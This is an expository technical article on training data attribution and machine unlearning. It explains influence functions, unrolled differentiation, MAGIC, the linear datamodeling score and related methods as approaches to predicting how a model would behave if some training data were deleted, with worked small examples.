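# Influence functions, datamodels and machine unlearning as forms of the data deletion problem

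## Training data as an input, and the data deletion problem

A machine-learning model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model performs well on a set of examples, called the training data. The training data shape nearly everything the finished model does, but the parameters contain no separate entry for any one example. Deleting a photograph from a disk therefore does not change an image generator that has already learned from it. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) notes that removing someone's records from a dataset changes nothing in the model's parameters unless the developer trains the model again.

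Three lines of research study this dependence. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, measure how much a model's output changes when one training example is given slightly more or less weight. Datamodels predict the output directly from the list of training examples. Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that it looks as though certain examples had never been in the training set. Work on influence functions and datamodels is mostly called data attribution, while unlearning owes much to privacy law and the right to have one's data erased.

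Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proposes that one technical problem, which he calls the data deletion problem, is at the core of all this work. A developer may do a reasonable amount of computation in advance, and must then quickly predict what the model would have done if training had left out a given part of the data. Testing Gunn's proposal requires stating each task exactly, which is easier if we treat the training data as the input to a function.

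### Training as a function

Each training example has a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on that example, and the training loss is the sum of these numbers over the dataset. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Training a neural network consists mostly of a long series of such steps. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes the curvature of the loss, which is how the slopes change as the parameters move.

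Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use a compact notation for the whole pipeline, which they borrow from earlier work on datamodels. Each of the n training examples gets a training weight w_i, a number that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 keeps the example, a weight of 0 deletes it, and a value in between makes it count for less. The learning algorithm A takes the full list of weights w = (w_1, …, w_n) and returns the parameters of the trained model. Everything else about training, such as the architecture or the size of the steps, sits inside A. A measurement φ then reads one number off the trained model, for instance its loss on a particular test image. Chaining the two gives the model output function

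f(w) = φ(A(w)),

which leads straight from a choice of data to a number.

The simplest training loop shows how a weight acts. Suppose the algorithm visits the examples one at a time, and at example i it updates the parameters θ by

θ ← θ − w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ),

where ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on example i. With w_i = 1 this is an ordinary training step. With w_i = 0 the parameters stay where they are, and the run continues as if the example were absent. Gunn's introductory example has this form, except that he works with "downweights", which equal 1 − w_i, so that in his paper 1 means deleted and 0 means kept.

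Let D be the deletion set, the examples to leave out. The unlearning literature calls D the forget set and the remaining data the retain set. Let **1** be the list of n ones, and let **1**_D be the list with a one for each member of D and zeros elsewhere. Ordinary training gives f(**1**), and training without D gives f(**1** − **1**_D). Gunn fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters, so that f has a single value for each w, and Ilyas and Engstrom do the same.

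Training again without D and measuring the resulting model always gives the correct value of f(**1** − **1**_D), by definition, but it requires a full training run. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that in linear regression a formula for f makes retraining unnecessary, but that such a formula is rarely available elsewhere.

### Four numbers and their mean

A dataset small enough to check by hand makes the definitions concrete. The training examples are 0, 0, 4 and 4. The model has one parameter θ, and its loss on an example x is (θ − x)². The weighted training loss is therefore Σ w_i(θ − x_i)², with gradient 2Σ w_i(θ − x_i), and the gradient vanishes when θ is the weighted mean:

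A(w) = (w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4) / (w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4).

The Hessian here is a single number, 2Σ w_i, which equals 8 at full training. The measurement is φ(θ) = θ, so f(w) is the mean.

Training on all the data gives 2. Retraining without one of the 4s gives 4/3, and retraining without both gives 0. Keeping both 4s but setting the weight of one to ½ gives 12/7 (about 1.71), which is between 2 and 4/3. The dataset is so small that every possible retraining fits in a small table.

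| Examples kept | no 4 | one 4 | both 4s |
|---|---|---|---|
| no 0 | undefined | 4 | 4 |
| one 0 | 0 | 2 | 8/3 |
| both 0s | 0 | 4/3 | 2 |

The sixteen subsets of the data fit into nine cells because the two 0s are interchangeable, and so are the two 4s. One cell has no value because the empty subset has no mean.

### The data deletion problem

Gunn defines a data deletion scheme as a pair of algorithms, precomputation and prediction. Precomputation takes the learning algorithm A and the training data, and outputs the trained model and any auxiliary information the designer wants to keep. It may use about as many resources as training the model. Prediction then takes a deletion set D and a measurement φ, and must estimate f(**1** − **1**_D) much faster than retraining could, ideally in a time that does not grow with the number of training examples. The scheme has error ε for a given D and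 φ if the estimate is within ε of the true value.

The order in which these inputs arrive matters, as Gunn's example shows. A new AI model is trained on data that includes an artist's work. Later, the model generates a picture x that looks related to that work, and the artist wants to know whether the relationship is causal. With a data deletion scheme, someone searches the training data for the artist's pictures and calls that set D. The measurement φ is the probability that the model produces x. The prediction algorithm then returns the probability that a model trained without D would have produced x. If this probability is close to the original one, the model would have made the picture anyway. If it is much lower, the artist's work contributed something that the rest of the data could not replace.

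The developer could not have prepared for this φ, because x did not exist during training. Precomputation therefore has to work for measurements that are chosen later. Gunn treats this as a hard requirement, and he sees the need to specify the measurement in advance as the main drawback of Ilyas and Engstrom's method.

The artist is asking only what the model would have done without their work. Cherian's reading-group slides, *Data Attribution*, sort attribution methods into three kinds: corroborative methods, such as generating a citation for an output; game-theoretic methods, which divide credit among the examples according to axioms; and predictive methods, which include influence functions and datamodels. Only predictive methods bear directly on the artist's question. Resemblance is weak evidence, and Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) warn in *TRAK* that visual similarity is an incomplete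 guide to how much one picture affects a model's behaviour on another. A training picture may look very much like x and have made no difference to it, because the model had learned the same thing from a thousand other pictures.

### Retraining every time, or storing every answer

A developer could skip precomputation and retrain whenever a request comes in. The answers would be exact, but each would require a training run. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on attribution for text-to-image models, reports that training one such model on the image collection MS-COCO takes about 8 GPU-days just to produce minimally meaningful images. An artist who wanted to know the effect of removing each of two series of paintings, and of removing both, would need three runs. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated retraining as computationally prohibitive for today's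 generative models, even when it is done only to evaluate a method.

The opposite policy is to retrain in advance for every possible deletion set and look up the answer on request. A dataset of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, so the count doubles with each added example. The four numbers have sixteen subsets, all listed in the table above. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) study this kind of table for grouped training data in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. One of their tasks has 24 groups, which gives 16,777,216 subsets, and they fit their predictors to at most 1,024 of these, or about 0.006 percent. With 40 groups, the table would have more than a trillion entries.

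Even if requests are restricted to deleting two examples, a table of all possible deletions would be too large to compute, because a million training examples form about half a trillion pairs. Each entry would also have to be an entire trained model, because φ is not known when the table is built.

Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, rule out the table by definition. They allow a "reasonable" amount of precomputation before a request arrives, and explain that "reasonable" is meant to exclude training a model on each subset of the data. Gunn uses the same word in his statement of the problem. The difficulty is thus entirely computational, because either policy would work with unlimited time.

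Sometimes the retrained parameter can be computed without retraining. For the four numbers, it is enough to store their sum, 8, and their count, 4. Deleting D means subtracting its sum from the stored sum and its size from the stored count, then dividing the new sum by the new count. Deleting one 4 gives (8 − 4)/(4 − 1) = 4/3, and deleting both gives (8 − 8)/(4 − 2) = 0. The result is exact, and the work depends only on the size of D, however large the dataset is. Because this method gives the retrained parameter itself, any φ can then be applied to it. By Gunn's definition, this is a perfect data deletion scheme.

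In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) list linearity of this sort among the principles that make deletion efficient. They note that fast deletion methods already existed for linear models and for nearest-neighbour methods, which do little more than store the data and look it up when queried. They added two versions of k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups around k centres, and reported deletion more than 100 times as efficient on average across six datasets.

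Neural networks have no such running total. Each example contributes to the mean independently of the others, but in the training loop above, the gradient at the fifth example depends on where the first four left the parameters. Removing the first example therefore changes the starting point of every later step, and finding the result without repeating those steps requires approximation.

### The other meaning of "data deletion"

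Before Gunn, the phrase "data deletion" already had a meaning in machine learning, and a different one. Ginart and colleagues open their paper with an email from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million participants. Some of the participants had withdrawn, and the email told researchers to stop using their data. By then researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. The natural remedy is to fix the classifiers, and this is what Ginart and colleagues mean by deletion: an operation that takes the dataset, the trained model and the index of one example, and returns a new model. The new model must have the same probability distribution as one trained from scratch on the remaining data. (They speak of distributions because training can involve chance.)

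Izzo and colleagues use the phrase in the same way, for processing a trained model to remove the effect of certain points, though they only approximate the retrained model. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, use it more broadly, drawing on law and cryptography. They ask whether a whole data collector, a system that takes in records and requests to delete them, complies with those requests. A learned model is one of the things such a collector may maintain. Gunn acknowledges in a footnote that the term has several meanings in the literature.

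In the example of the four numbers, the older task is to overwrite the stored 2 with 4/3. Gunn's task is to keep the stored 2 and answer "4/3" when someone asks what would have happened without one of the 4s. That answer is enough for the artist, who wants to establish a fact about how a picture came about, but not for a Biobank participant who has withdrawn and wants the 2 removed.

The two tasks still have a lot in common. In both, retraining is the standard of correctness and a valid but slow solution. A fast method for the older task also solves the newer one, because the measurement can be taken on the altered model. It is harder to use a solution to the newer task for the older one, because correctly predicting how the model would behave without the participant's data leaves the original parameters, which that data helped to shape, on the server. The older task is now usually called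 machine unlearning, so "data deletion problem" can refer to the prediction task.

### Checking predictions against retraining

A prediction about a retrained model can only be right or wrong by comparison with retrained models, and since no one can train on every subset, evaluators take a sample. Their usual yardstick is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced for comparing attribution methods. Such a method gives each training example i a score τ_i for a particular output, say the loss on one test image. Most of these methods treat the importance of a group as the sum of the importances of its members, so Park and colleagues turn the scores into a prediction by adding them up over the examples in the training subset. The LDS then comes out of four steps:

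1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the true output.
3. Add up the scores of the examples in each subset to get the predicted output.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the true and the predicted outputs, that is, the correlation between their rankings.

The score for a test set is the average over its examples. A value of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and a value near 0 means its ordering is unrelated to the true one. Ilyas and Engstrom use the same procedure with any predictor of f in place of the summed scores.

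The LDS is a weaker standard than Gunn's because it compares only rankings, whereas a data deletion scheme must come within ε of the true number. For example, if the training subsets are all pairs from 0, 0, 4, 4, their true means are 0, 2 or 4. An attribution method that scores each 0 as 0 and each 4 as 1 predicts 0, 1 or 2. These predictions are half the true means, but they rank the subsets perfectly, so the LDS is 1. It would still be 1 if the method scored each 4 as 1,000.

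Existing methods have this problem. When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted the predictions of TRAK and of EK-FAC, another established attribution method, the values were not of the right order of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot as the true losses. A ranking is of little help to an artist who wants to know the probability of a picture.

Drawing the subsets at random is also a limitation. Suppose each subset keeps half of the training data, which includes 200 pictures by the artist. The chance that a given subset leaves out all 200 is roughly 1 in 2²⁰⁰, so in practice the evaluation will never include the deletion the artist cares about. Gunn points out more generally that random changes to the data may miss many of the most important uses, such as removing many closely related examples at once. A high LDS is therefore good evidence that a method predicts the effects of scattered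 deletions, but much weaker evidence that it predicts the effect of deleting an artist's whole body of work.

Estimating the LDS also takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models are enough. For text-to-image models, *Concept-TRAK* assumes 64 or more at 8 GPU-days each, which comes to over 500 GPU-days for a set of barely usable generators. *Concept-TRAK* therefore replaces the LDS with a check on whether the top-ranked training images contain the concept in question. This check takes far less compute, but it doesn't test what retraining would produce, so it can't settle a causal question.

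Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, who describe the LDS as the standard metric of the field, try to bring the cost down. Part of it comes from chance in training, for which evaluators compensate by training several models on each subset and averaging their outputs. The leftover noise still drags the score towards zero. With R runs per subset, Vary and colleagues show, the correlation shrinks by a factor of

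1 / √(1 + λ/R),

where λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. (The formula holds for the ordinary Pearson correlation, and they convert the result to ranks afterwards.)

Vary and colleagues estimate λ at 3.43 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset. By their formula, a method that predicted the average outcome perfectly would reach an LDS of only about 0.77 with the usual five runs per subset. For the language model BERT on a question-answering dataset, λ is 0.19, and the same method would fall about 2 percent short of a perfect score. An LDS of 0.7 is therefore close to the maximum for ResNet-9 but well below it for BERT, which makes raw scores from different papers hard to compare. By estimating λ and correcting for it, Vary and colleagues could reproduce the five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

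### Gunn's claim

Gunn describes influence functions, data selection, datamodeling and machine unlearning as variations on the question of how a model depends on its data. He writes that the exact formulation differs between applications, but "they are all addressed by data deletion." This is a remark in the paper's introduction, not one of its theorems, and its strength depends heavily on what "addressed" means.

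Cherian's slides define data selection as the search for the k examples, out of a larger pool, that give the lowest loss on some target task. In the notation above, that means finding the list of weights with k ones and the rest zeros that minimizes f. If the pool is 0, 0, 4, 4 and the target is a mean of 4, the best choice for k = 2 is to keep both 4s. A data deletion scheme would help, because it could evaluate any candidate set without training a model on it, but it would not narrow down which candidates to try. The four numbers have only six pairs, but there are far too many ways to pick a thousand examples from a million to try them all.

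Linear datamodels avoid the search over subsets by assuming that each example has a separate, additive effect on the loss. The best set is then the k examples with the lowest scores, but a general prediction algorithm doesn't provide such a list. Selection may also discard most of the pool, whereas Gunn defines prediction for a small deletion set. So for data selection the claim seems true in a modest sense, because a data deletion algorithm would handle the computationally demanding inner step but not the search.

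The other items on Gunn's list differ from the data deletion problem. An influence function is a derivative with respect to a training example's weight, taken at full training, so it describes small changes in that weight, whereas deletion reduces the weight to zero. A datamodel has to cover every subset of the training data with one simple formula. Unlearning has to produce a model, and Gunn cautions later in the paper that data deletion alone is not a complete solution to machine unlearning and that naive uses of it can harm privacy.

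## Influence functions and the effect of a small change in weight

Frank Hampel proposed influence functions in 1974 as part of robust statistics, which studies how far a few bad observations can distort an estimate. According to *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions* (2018), their purpose was to describe how stable different estimators are when a sample contains outliers or partly departs from the assumed model.

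Hampel's definition treats the data as a probability distribution P and the estimate as a quantity T(P) that depends on it. In the form that *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives, one mixes a small share ε of a single point x into the distribution,

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εδ_x,

where δ_x stands for a distribution that always yields x. The influence function at x is the derivative of T(P_ε) with respect to ε, taken at ε = 0. For the mean of 0, 0, 4 and 4, T(P_ε) equals (1 − ε)·2 + εx, so the influence of x is x − 2. A 4 has influence 2, and a stray reading of 1,000 would have influence 998. This number has no upper limit, which is why one wild observation can drag a mean anywhere. Robust statisticians therefore look for estimators with a bounded influence function, such as the median.

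Koh and Liang brought the idea into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). In their version, the estimate is some behaviour f of a trained model, such as its loss on a test image, and the observation is a training example. The influence function is the list of derivatives ∂f/∂w_i with respect to the training weights, taken at w = **1**. The problem is to compute these derivatives without retraining.

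### The inverse-Hessian formula

Suppose that θ = A(w) minimizes the weighted training loss Σ w_iℓ_i(θ). The gradient vanishes at a minimum, so

Σ w_i∇ℓ_i(θ) = 0.

If someone changes a weight slightly, θ has to move so that the equation still holds. We can find out how far by differentiating both sides with respect to one weight, w_j. That weight enters the sum directly, as the factor in front of ∇ℓ_j, and also indirectly, because θ depends on it. The two contributions give

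∇ℓ_j(θ) + H · ∂θ/∂w_j = 0,

where H = Σ w_i∇²ℓ_i(θ) is the Hessian of the training loss. Solving for the derivative of the parameters, and then applying the chain rule to get from the parameters to the measurement, we have

∂θ/∂w_j = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_j(θ) and ∂f/∂w_j = −∇φ(θ)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ_j(θ).

This is implicit differentiation, which gives the derivative of A without requiring a formula for A. The vector −∇ℓ_j is the pull of example j on the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the pull into a movement, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it is steeply curved. The gradient of φ then picks out the part of the movement that affects the measurement. Koh and Liang's version, which *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reproduces, averages the losses instead of summing them as above, which changes the result only by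 a factor of n.

The derivation requires a converged model, since otherwise the gradient isn't zero to begin with. It also requires a unique minimum, since otherwise the weights on the training examples don't determine θ. As Bae, Ng and colleagues explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the usual way to ensure uniqueness is to assume a strongly convex objective, one that curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. This also makes the Hessian invertible. The formula is reliable only for small changes in weight.

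### From a small change to a deletion

To turn the derivative into a deletion method, one follows the tangent line at full training for the whole step:

f(**1** − **1**_D) ≈ f(**1**) − Σ_{j∈D} ∂f/∂w_j.

This already has the form of a data deletion scheme. The precomputation step trains the model and gathers information about H. Given a measurement φ, the prediction step solves one linear system to get H⁻¹∇φ, takes its inner product with the loss gradient of each example in D, and adds up the results. Since H does not depend on φ, precomputation does not require knowing the measurement.

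For the four numbers, the gradient of the loss on a 4 at θ = 2 is 2(2 − 4) = −4, and H is 8, so the derivative of θ with respect to that example's weight is 4/8 = 0.5. The predicted mean without one 4 is therefore 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while the actual mean is 4/3. Without both 4s, the predicted mean is 1 and the actual mean is 0.

The formula gives the exact derivative, so the error must come from the size of the step. With weight w on one of the 4s, the mean is (4 + 4w)/(3 + w), and its slope is 8/(3 + w)². The slope is 0.5 at w = 1 and rises to 0.89 at w = 0. If the weight is reduced only to 0.9, the tangent gives a mean of 1.95, while the true mean is 1.949. When both 4s lose weight together, the slope quadruples as their weight falls from 1 to 0, which is why the error is much larger.

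A simple correction makes the estimate for the single deletion exact. Each example contributes 2 to the Hessian, so deleting one lowers H from 8 to 6, but the formula still divides by 8. Statisticians call the example's share of the curvature, h = 2/8 = 1/4, its leverage. Dividing the estimated change by 1 − h gives −0.5/(3/4) = −2/3, and 2 − 2/3 is the correct 4/3. The same correction makes leave-one-out predictions exact in ordinary linear regression, where the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With one parameter and 50,000 examples, h is negligible, but it matters when a model has nearly as many parameters as examples. Adding two separately corrected effects doesn't give the right answer for the double deletion, because 2 − 2/3 − 2/3 is 2/3 and the correct value is 0.

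Hampel's definition gives 4/3 without any correction. Setting ε = −1/3 in his mixture removes exactly one of the 4s and scales up the weights of the other three numbers so that they sum to 1, and the mean is a linear function of that mixture. The accuracy of a first-order prediction therefore depends partly on which quantity one varies.

### Trouble in neural networks

A network with d parameters has a Hessian with d² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of d³ operations. Koh and Liang avoided this with iterative methods that approximate the product of H⁻¹ and a vector without constructing H. The formula fails if the Hessian has zero or negative eigenvalues, as a network's may, so they also added a damping term, replacing H with H + λI for some λ > 0. Damping makes every estimated movement smaller. With λ = 8 in the example of the four numbers, the estimated effect of deleting a 4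 would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

For models that meet the premises, such as logistic regression with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the estimates agree well with retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi tested the estimates on deep networks, using datasets ranging from the small Iris dataset to ImageNet. They found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small convolutional networks but often erroneous for very deep and wide networks such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also varied strongly with the weight decay, the architecture, and the test example.

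In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause still unclear and re-examined the earlier experiments and the metrics behind them. Their doubt is reasonable, because a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining has at least two possible explanations: the estimate may be bad, or the leave-one-out effect may be so small that randomness in training hides it.

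Some of the trouble certainly lies in the estimate. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined five assumptions behind influence functions to find which one causes the trouble. The lack of convexity was less serious than expected. They prove that if the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point (a place where the gradient is zero), then the slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, and the inverse-Hessian formula correctly gives the direction towards it. Inverting the Hessian is a worse problem in practice. In their ResNet experiments, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, so their damping of about 10⁻⁴ was too small to make every eigenvalue positive. To address this, they compute only in the directions with the largest eigenvalues and hold the parameters fixed in all others.

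However, training may not reach a nearby stationary point even when one exists. A network's loss has many stationary points, and a new run without example j may end at a quite different one.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues (2022) took the mismatch between influence functions and retraining apart. They split it into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap. An influence function describes a movement away from the current parameters, whereas retraining normally starts from random ones. When the loss has several minima, the two may arrive at different places.
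2. The proximity gap. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on leaving the current parameters, so the estimate describes a model that stays closer to the original than retraining would.
3. The non-convergence gap. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. If the comparison model trains further, the difference between the two models includes the effect of the extra training.
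4. The linearization error, which comes from following the tangent for a full step.
5. The solver error, which comes from solving the linear system inexactly.

Bae and colleagues measured each part of the mismatch in tasks that included regression, image classification and language modelling. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of it. For most networks, the linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. They conclude that influence functions are a good approximation to a precisely defined quantity other than the retrained model.

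Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not it had converged. To remove example j, one minimizes

Σ_i D_i(θ, θˢ) − ℓ_j(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

D_i is the Bregman divergence between the new and old models' outputs on example i. For a convex loss L and two outputs u and u′, it equals L(u) − L(u′) − ∇L(u′)ᵀ(u − u′). This is how much the loss at u exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from u′, and it is zero when the outputs agree. The objective therefore raises the loss on example j and penalizes changes to the model's other predictions and to its parameters. Its solution, as a function of how much weight example j loses, is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

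The effect is easy to see with an unfinished run on the four numbers. Start at θ = 0 and take one gradient step of size 1/16. The gradient at 0 is −16, so the step ends at θ = 1, halfway to the mean. For squared loss, D_i is just (θ − θˢ)². The possible answers to "what would θ have been without one of the 4s?" now come apart:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Repeat the single step without the 4 | 0.5 |
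| Train to convergence without the 4 | 4/3 |
| PBRF from θ = 1, without damping | 0 |
| Influence function at θ = 1 | 0.25 |

Training to convergence raises θ from 1 to 4/3, although removing a 4 should lower it. Bae and colleagues regard this kind of change as a nuisance and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect. Their argument is reasonable if the comparison model trains for longer than the original. But the goal in the data deletion problem is to find the result of running the same procedure A on less data. That result is 0.5 here, and neither the PBRF nor the influence function equals it.

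The PBRF has become a standard way to justify influence functions for networks. Grosse and colleagues adopted it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), together with the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian, a substitute for H that has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the model's outputs. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the same substitute and stresses that it gives the exact influence for the PBRF, not an approximation for the original objective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as an answer to the poor performance of the original form. Using the PBRF to find mislabelled or unusually important examples seems well founded. But it is the wrong target for the artist who wants to know the probability of a picture under a retrained model, so an estimator could match it perfectly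 and still give a wrong answer.

### Differentiating through the training run

The alternative is to drop the assumption of a minimum and differentiate the steps that the computer actually took. This is called unrolled differentiation. Let r_t be the derivative of the parameters at step t with respect to w_j. For gradient descent with step size η_t, the chain rule gives

r_{t+1} = (I − η_tH_t)r_t − η_t∇ℓ_j(θ_t),

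where H_t is the Hessian of the loss at that step, and the last term is present only if the step uses example j. The last term is the example's direct push. The factor in front of r_t describes how the rest of training reacts to earlier pushes, by shrinking them in directions of positive curvature and amplifying them where the curvature is negative.

In the one-step run above, r_1 is 0.5, so the predicted θ without the 4 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is exactly right. A second step takes θ to 1.5. The earlier push shrinks by half, to 0.25, and the example adds a new push of 0.375, so r_2 = 0.625. The predicted θ without the 4 is now 1.5 − 0.625 = 0.875, but repeating both steps without it gives 0.8125.

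TracIn, a popular attribution method from 2020, adds up the direct effects at each training step but leaves out how later steps respond to earlier changes. For the same two steps, it would estimate the effect as 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875 and so predict 0.625. Schioppa and colleagues identified the missing term. They note that the sum is the same whatever the order of the steps, whereas in real training an early change alters every later step.

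The same recursion led them to the assumption whose failure they consider fatal, which is that the derivative stays moderate in size. A first-order prediction is only useful if it does, and they found that the derivative grows faster than linearly with the number of steps. Two runs that differ by a tiny change in the loss drift apart until a first-order approximation can't describe the difference. They conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps on a changed loss, and that the predictions become less accurate after that. On this reading the method is still useful, because a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples were enough to correct wrong predictions in their language and vision tasks.

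Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable result about long runs in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They prove that if the step sizes shrink suitably and training settles into a local minimum, then under some further conditions r_t converges to the inverse-Hessian formula plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof does not require the loss to be convex. In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 90 percent late in training. If the run ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some direction, they expect the derivative to diverge. Schioppa and colleagues hold that optimizers for neural networks usually do end at saddle points, so much of the disagreement is about where training stops.

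Unrolling needs the parameters from every training step, which quickly exceeds the available memory. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no one who had applied the exact method to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. The long product of factors I − ηH then reduces to a matrix exponential that can be estimated from a few saved checkpoints.

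With a single segment, SOURCE roughly reduces to the damped influence function. The damping, which practitioners otherwise tune by hand, is 1/(ηK) for a segment of K steps with step size η. A short run needs heavy damping because training has had little time to move the parameters in the flatter directions.

In tests with models of up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE generally ranked the outputs of retrained models more accurately than influence functions, TRAK and TracIn did. Its advantage was clearest for models trained for only three epochs (passes through the data) and for models trained on one dataset and then another. An ordinary influence function cannot separate two such stages. With six checkpoints, SOURCE requires six times as much computation as an influence function that approximates the Hessian in the same way.

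### MAGIC and the exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom showed that the exact derivative can be computed for much larger models. Their method, MAGIC, computes a metagradient, which is a gradient taken through the entire training run with respect to a choice made before it, in this case the weights on the training examples. MAGIC starts with the gradient of φ at the final parameters and passes it back through each training step, from the last to the first. At each step it records how much every example in the batch contributed. Summing these contributions gives ∂f/∂w for all n examples at once.

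The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order. The REPLAY algorithm, from earlier work by Engstrom, Ilyas and others, supplies them by recomputing parts of the run. For T training steps, it takes about T + T log T steps in total but keeps only about log T states in memory.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random subsets of the training data, retrained with every random choice held fixed, and computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and true losses. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the examples deleted, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best existing methods about 0.25. Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on instruction data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. On this task MAGIC scored 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than random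 guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true ones in absolute size.

The exact derivative predicts so well here that it implies a linear approximation is adequate for these models and small random deletions, and that the older methods failed mainly because they computed the derivative incorrectly. This is hard to reconcile with the view that first-order predictions must become less accurate over a training run. Part of the explanation is that Ilyas and Engstrom chose training procedures for which the derivative behaves well.

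A training procedure is smooth if a small change in the weights leads to only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. This makes the procedure smooth, but the method can no longer attribute anything to the data from those first steps.

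Even an exact derivative gives only a linear estimate of the effect of deleting data. For the converged mean of the four numbers, MAGIC would give the same 1.5 as the inverse-Hessian formula. In the experiments, the scores fell as the share of deleted data rose towards 20 percent, which Ilyas and Engstrom attribute to curvature in f that no linear predictor can capture.

MAGIC's remaining limit is computing time, because each measurement needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, this takes about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower for one image, but their running time hardly grows with more images. MAGIC's grows in proportion to the number of images, so a thousand would require the equivalent of several thousand training runs.

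### Fewer passes for many queries

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) proposed two ways to reduce this computation. It builds on the fact that differentiation is linear. If the backward pass starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients, it returns the same weighted sum of their influence functions, so one pass can collect some information about hundreds of queries.

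With 500 queries and a budget of 50 passes, the task is to choose 50 informative combinations and estimate all 500 influence functions from the results. Each estimate is the closest approximation one can build from the 50 measured lists. Finding this approximation takes one additional forward pass through training per combination, an idea Chen and colleagues credit to Gunn.

The best combinations depend on how one counts errors, because influence functions vary widely in size. On CIFAR-10, the largest and smallest differed by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the top quarter of the queries accounted for over 99 percent of the total squared size. MAGE, the first of the two algorithms, minimizes the total squared error, so it recovers the large influence functions almost perfectly but gives little weight to the small ones. SPELL rescales the queries so that each counts equally, which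 suits the LDS because the LDS averages over queries.

The table gives the LDS for 500 queries after 1 percent of the data was deleted at random. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories.

| Method | Passes | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
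| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Both algorithms beat the practical alternatives on their own objective, but they lose most of MAGIC's accuracy when they reduce its computation. On CIFAR-10, a tenfold reduction lowers the score to 0.34, not far above the 0.25 that Ilyas and Engstrom reported for older methods in a similar setting. Better combinations alone would not close the gap, since even an idealized version of SPELL, which chooses its directions with full knowledge of the true influence functions, reached only 0.39 with the same amount of computation. The influence functions of different queries seem to have too little in common for 50 lists to represent 500.

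The method also requires knowing the queries in advance. It builds the combinations from the queries' own gradients, so a picture left out of the precomputation would need at least one more pass.

### Which retrained model?

MAGIC's scores estimate the effect of retraining with a fixed seed, the number that determines all random choices in a run. Most earlier work aimed to estimate the average effect over seeds. The difference matters because retraining without D can produce a different model for each seed.

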